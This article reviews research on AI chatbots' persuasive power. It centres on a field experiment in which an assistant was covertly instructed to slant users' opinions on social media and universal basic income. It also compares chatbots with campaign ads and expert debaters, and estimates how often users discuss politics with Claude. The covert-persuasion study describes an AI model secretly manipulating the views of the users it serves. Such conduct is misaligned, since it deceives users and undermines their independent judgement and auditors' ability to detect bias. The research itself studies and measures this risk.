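The one-sided version made opinions of social media 0.168 SD more favourable (interval 0.095 to 0.240). The difference was 0.101 SD three weeks later and between 0.06 and 0.08 SD in the next four surveys. After about nine weeks it was 0.03 SD and no longer significant. A hidden lean can therefore noticeably affect opinions for weeks if people discuss the topic. The researchers didn't preregister this experiment, and about a third of the people they assigned didn't answer the first survey, though response rates were similar in the two groups.

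Most of the effect came from two of the five questions, both about harm. Agreement that too much social media harms young people's mental health fell by 0.18 SD, and agreement that scientists consider social media harmful fell by 0.19 SD. Agreement that social media helps people stay connected hardly changed. Perhaps most participants already believed it does, so leaving out the harms shifted their views more than praising the benefits.

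The question about scientists is partly factual, and the answers to it were still about 0.1 SD lower eight weeks after the first survey. People who became less sure that scientists agree may have become more accurate, since the balanced version's instruction described the research as mixed. To tell whether the assistant had misled them, the researchers would have had to establish what scientists think and score the answers against it.

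### What users noticed

Some people in the covert group noticed that something was wrong. The group agreed more than people who used the unmodified assistant that their assistant was trying to persuade them (by 0.13 SD) and that it felt biased (by 0.12 SD). The overt conversation raised the same two ratings by 1.55 and 1.28 SD compared with the chat about autumn.

The overt conversation moved opinion about ten times as far as the covert version and raised about twelve times as much suspicion of persuasion. By this rough measure, hiding the persuasion gained very little, because it reduced suspicion only slightly more than it reduced the effect on opinion. The comparison is loose because one set of ratings covered weeks of use and the other a single chat. The survey also had no question about what people thought the assistant was trying to persuade them of, so some of those who suspected it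 may have had the wrong topic in mind.

People in the covert group were also less willing to recommend the assistant or keep using it, by 0.11 SD in each case. These differences were only just significant after a correction for testing several questions (*p* = 0.049). Velez and colleagues conclude that a company that secretly persuades its users could drive some of them away. That is plausible, but people in the covert group trusted the assistant about as much as the others did and sent it about as many messages. Because they were paid for ten conversations a week, the experiment can't show whether they would have left without the payment.

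A more forceful assistant would probably have put people off more. The researchers took 437 messages that had led to a covert mention of UBI and generated new replies to them under the overt instruction. They scored both sets with a reward model, which predicts how much users will like a reply. The covert replies scored 0.41 SD higher. When the overt reply didn't bring up UBI, the scores were about the same.

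### Chatbots against adverts and expert persuaders

In other experiments, chatbots that overtly tried to persuade people have been more effective than established methods. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared chatbots with campaign videos lasting 30 to 60 seconds. The table shows how many percentage points each added to the share of people who agreed with its side.

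| Position argued | Four chatbots, average | Campaign video |
|---|---|---|
| Lower college fees for immigrants without legal status | 20.3 | 13.5 |
| Against a $15 minimum wage | 13.6 | 5.9 |

The second comparison is weaker because participants saw a blank page instead of the minimum-wage video, due to a technical fault, and the researchers used a result from an earlier study instead. That study found an effect of 9.7 points, which fell to 5.9 when the researchers reweighted its data to match the new participants, although they describe the differences between the two samples as small. The chatbots' effect was larger than either figure.

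They also had more time, as the chatbot wrote about 600 words in a typical conversation. But a conversation requires people to stay and reply, whereas a campaign can show a short video to people who never asked for it. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) argues that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them. Simon cites an estimate from the published version of Chen and colleagues' framework that chatbots cost $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. The saving is modest, even though a chatbot's words cost almost nothing, because these figures include the cost of reaching people.

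In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI models with elite debaters and professional canvassers. British participants rated a policy from 0 to 100 before and after a typed conversation. The models moved participants 4.6 points further than the 56 debaters, who included four world champions, and 5.9 points further than the canvassers. In a separate test, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with a chat about another topic, talking to the models raised donations by 21 pence, and talking to the canvassers raised them by 7 pence.

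The models' advantage came largely from how fast they write. They averaged 294 words per reply with almost no delay, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the models to similar speeds and lengths, they did no better than debaters who had practised against them (a difference of 0.0 points, interval −1.7 to 1.6). The covert assistant in the UBI experiment had an even tighter limit.

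Hackenburg and colleagues also asked participants for their opinions again five to ten months later. Among those who answered, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4. An overt chatbot's lasting influence may therefore depend on how often people talk with it, even if it is more persuasive than a human in every conversation.

### How often people discuss politics with chatbots

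Three analyses of conversations with Claude show how often users raise politics themselves. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) covers 250,000 American conversations from one week in September. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) gives figures for Election Day. Free Systems' *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* uses data that Anthropic released for April and May. The table also includes the share on the platform built for the UBI experiment.

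| Source | Period in 2026 | What counted | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free Systems | April and May | Politics and public records | About 0.5% |
| Velez and colleagues | August and September | The midterm elections | 0.74% |
| Anthropic | Late September | Politics, policy or social issues | 5.75% |
| Anthropic | Late September | Elections or voting | 0.51% |
| Anthropic | Late September | Whom or what to vote for | 0.01% |
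| Anthropic | Election Day | Politics, broadly defined | About 10% |
| Anthropic | Election Day | Elections or voting | More than 5% |

Estimates of how much chatbot use is political depend heavily on the definition and the date. Anthropic's broad category, which includes following the news, academic research on policy and dealing with government services, is more than ten times as large as the category for elections. The share about elections or voting was roughly ten times higher on Election Day than in late September. All the Claude figures come from one company's data, and people who use other chatbots may behave differently.

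These are again shares of conversations, not of people. If each conversation has a 0.51% chance of being about elections, someone who has 50 conversations in a month has a 23% chance of discussing elections at least once. The true share of such users who do so is probably lower, because political conversations cluster among people interested in politics. Velez and colleagues point out that these people's views tend to be the hardest to change.

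That reassurance is weaker for obscure contests, on which many people have no settled view. Anthropic found that people were much more likely to ask for help weighing their options or deciding how to vote in judicial races and on ballot measures. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) also describes voters who use AI to research their ballots and choose candidates.

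A model can frame a political issue even when the user hasn't asked for advice. According to Free Systems, only 3% of political conversations with Claude ended in advice or a recommendation, while nearly half ended in an explanation, which can also be slanted.

### What the field experiment says about framing

The UBI experiment made covert persuasion easier than usual in some ways and harder in others. The researchers picked an issue on which opinions should move easily, paid people to keep talking and added features that created openings for persuasion. The same method would probably have shifted opinions less on abortion or immigration. But the researchers also kept the instruction mild, and they neither trained the models to persuade nor gave them slanted sources. Participants had used the assistant for only about four weeks, and the consent form had warned them that they might see persuasive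 material.

More importantly for framing, the assistant had to bring up a proposal that the user usually hadn't mentioned. When a user has already asked about the bus measure, the assistant can slant its explanation without an odd change of subject that would arouse suspicion. A company could also slant its answers on many issues at once instead of looking for chances to mention one. Velez and colleagues reply that a broad lean would give auditors more chances to detect it. That is true if auditors have answers from before the lean began or another sound standard of comparison.

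The social media experiment is a better guide to this kind of influence, but it measures the effect only when everyone has a reason to discuss the topic. If a fifth of users ask about the bus measure, and a slanted answer moves each of them by the same 0.168 SD, the average shift across all users is 0.2 × 0.168, or about 0.034 SD. By the standard sample-size formula, detecting that difference between two groups 80% of the time would take about 14,000 people in each.

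Researchers can reduce this number by randomly assigning everyone in advance but comparing only the people who ask about the measure. These people should still be comparable across the two groups, because the assistant's answers can't have influenced whether someone asks for the first time if it has answered both groups the same way until then. Detecting a shift of 0.168 SD among them takes about 560 people per group, which means recruiting about 2,800 per group if a fifth of them ask. Multiplying the shift among those who ask by the share who ask gives the average effect on all users. Reporting both numbers lets others recalculate that average for a city where more or fewer people ask a chatbot about the measure.
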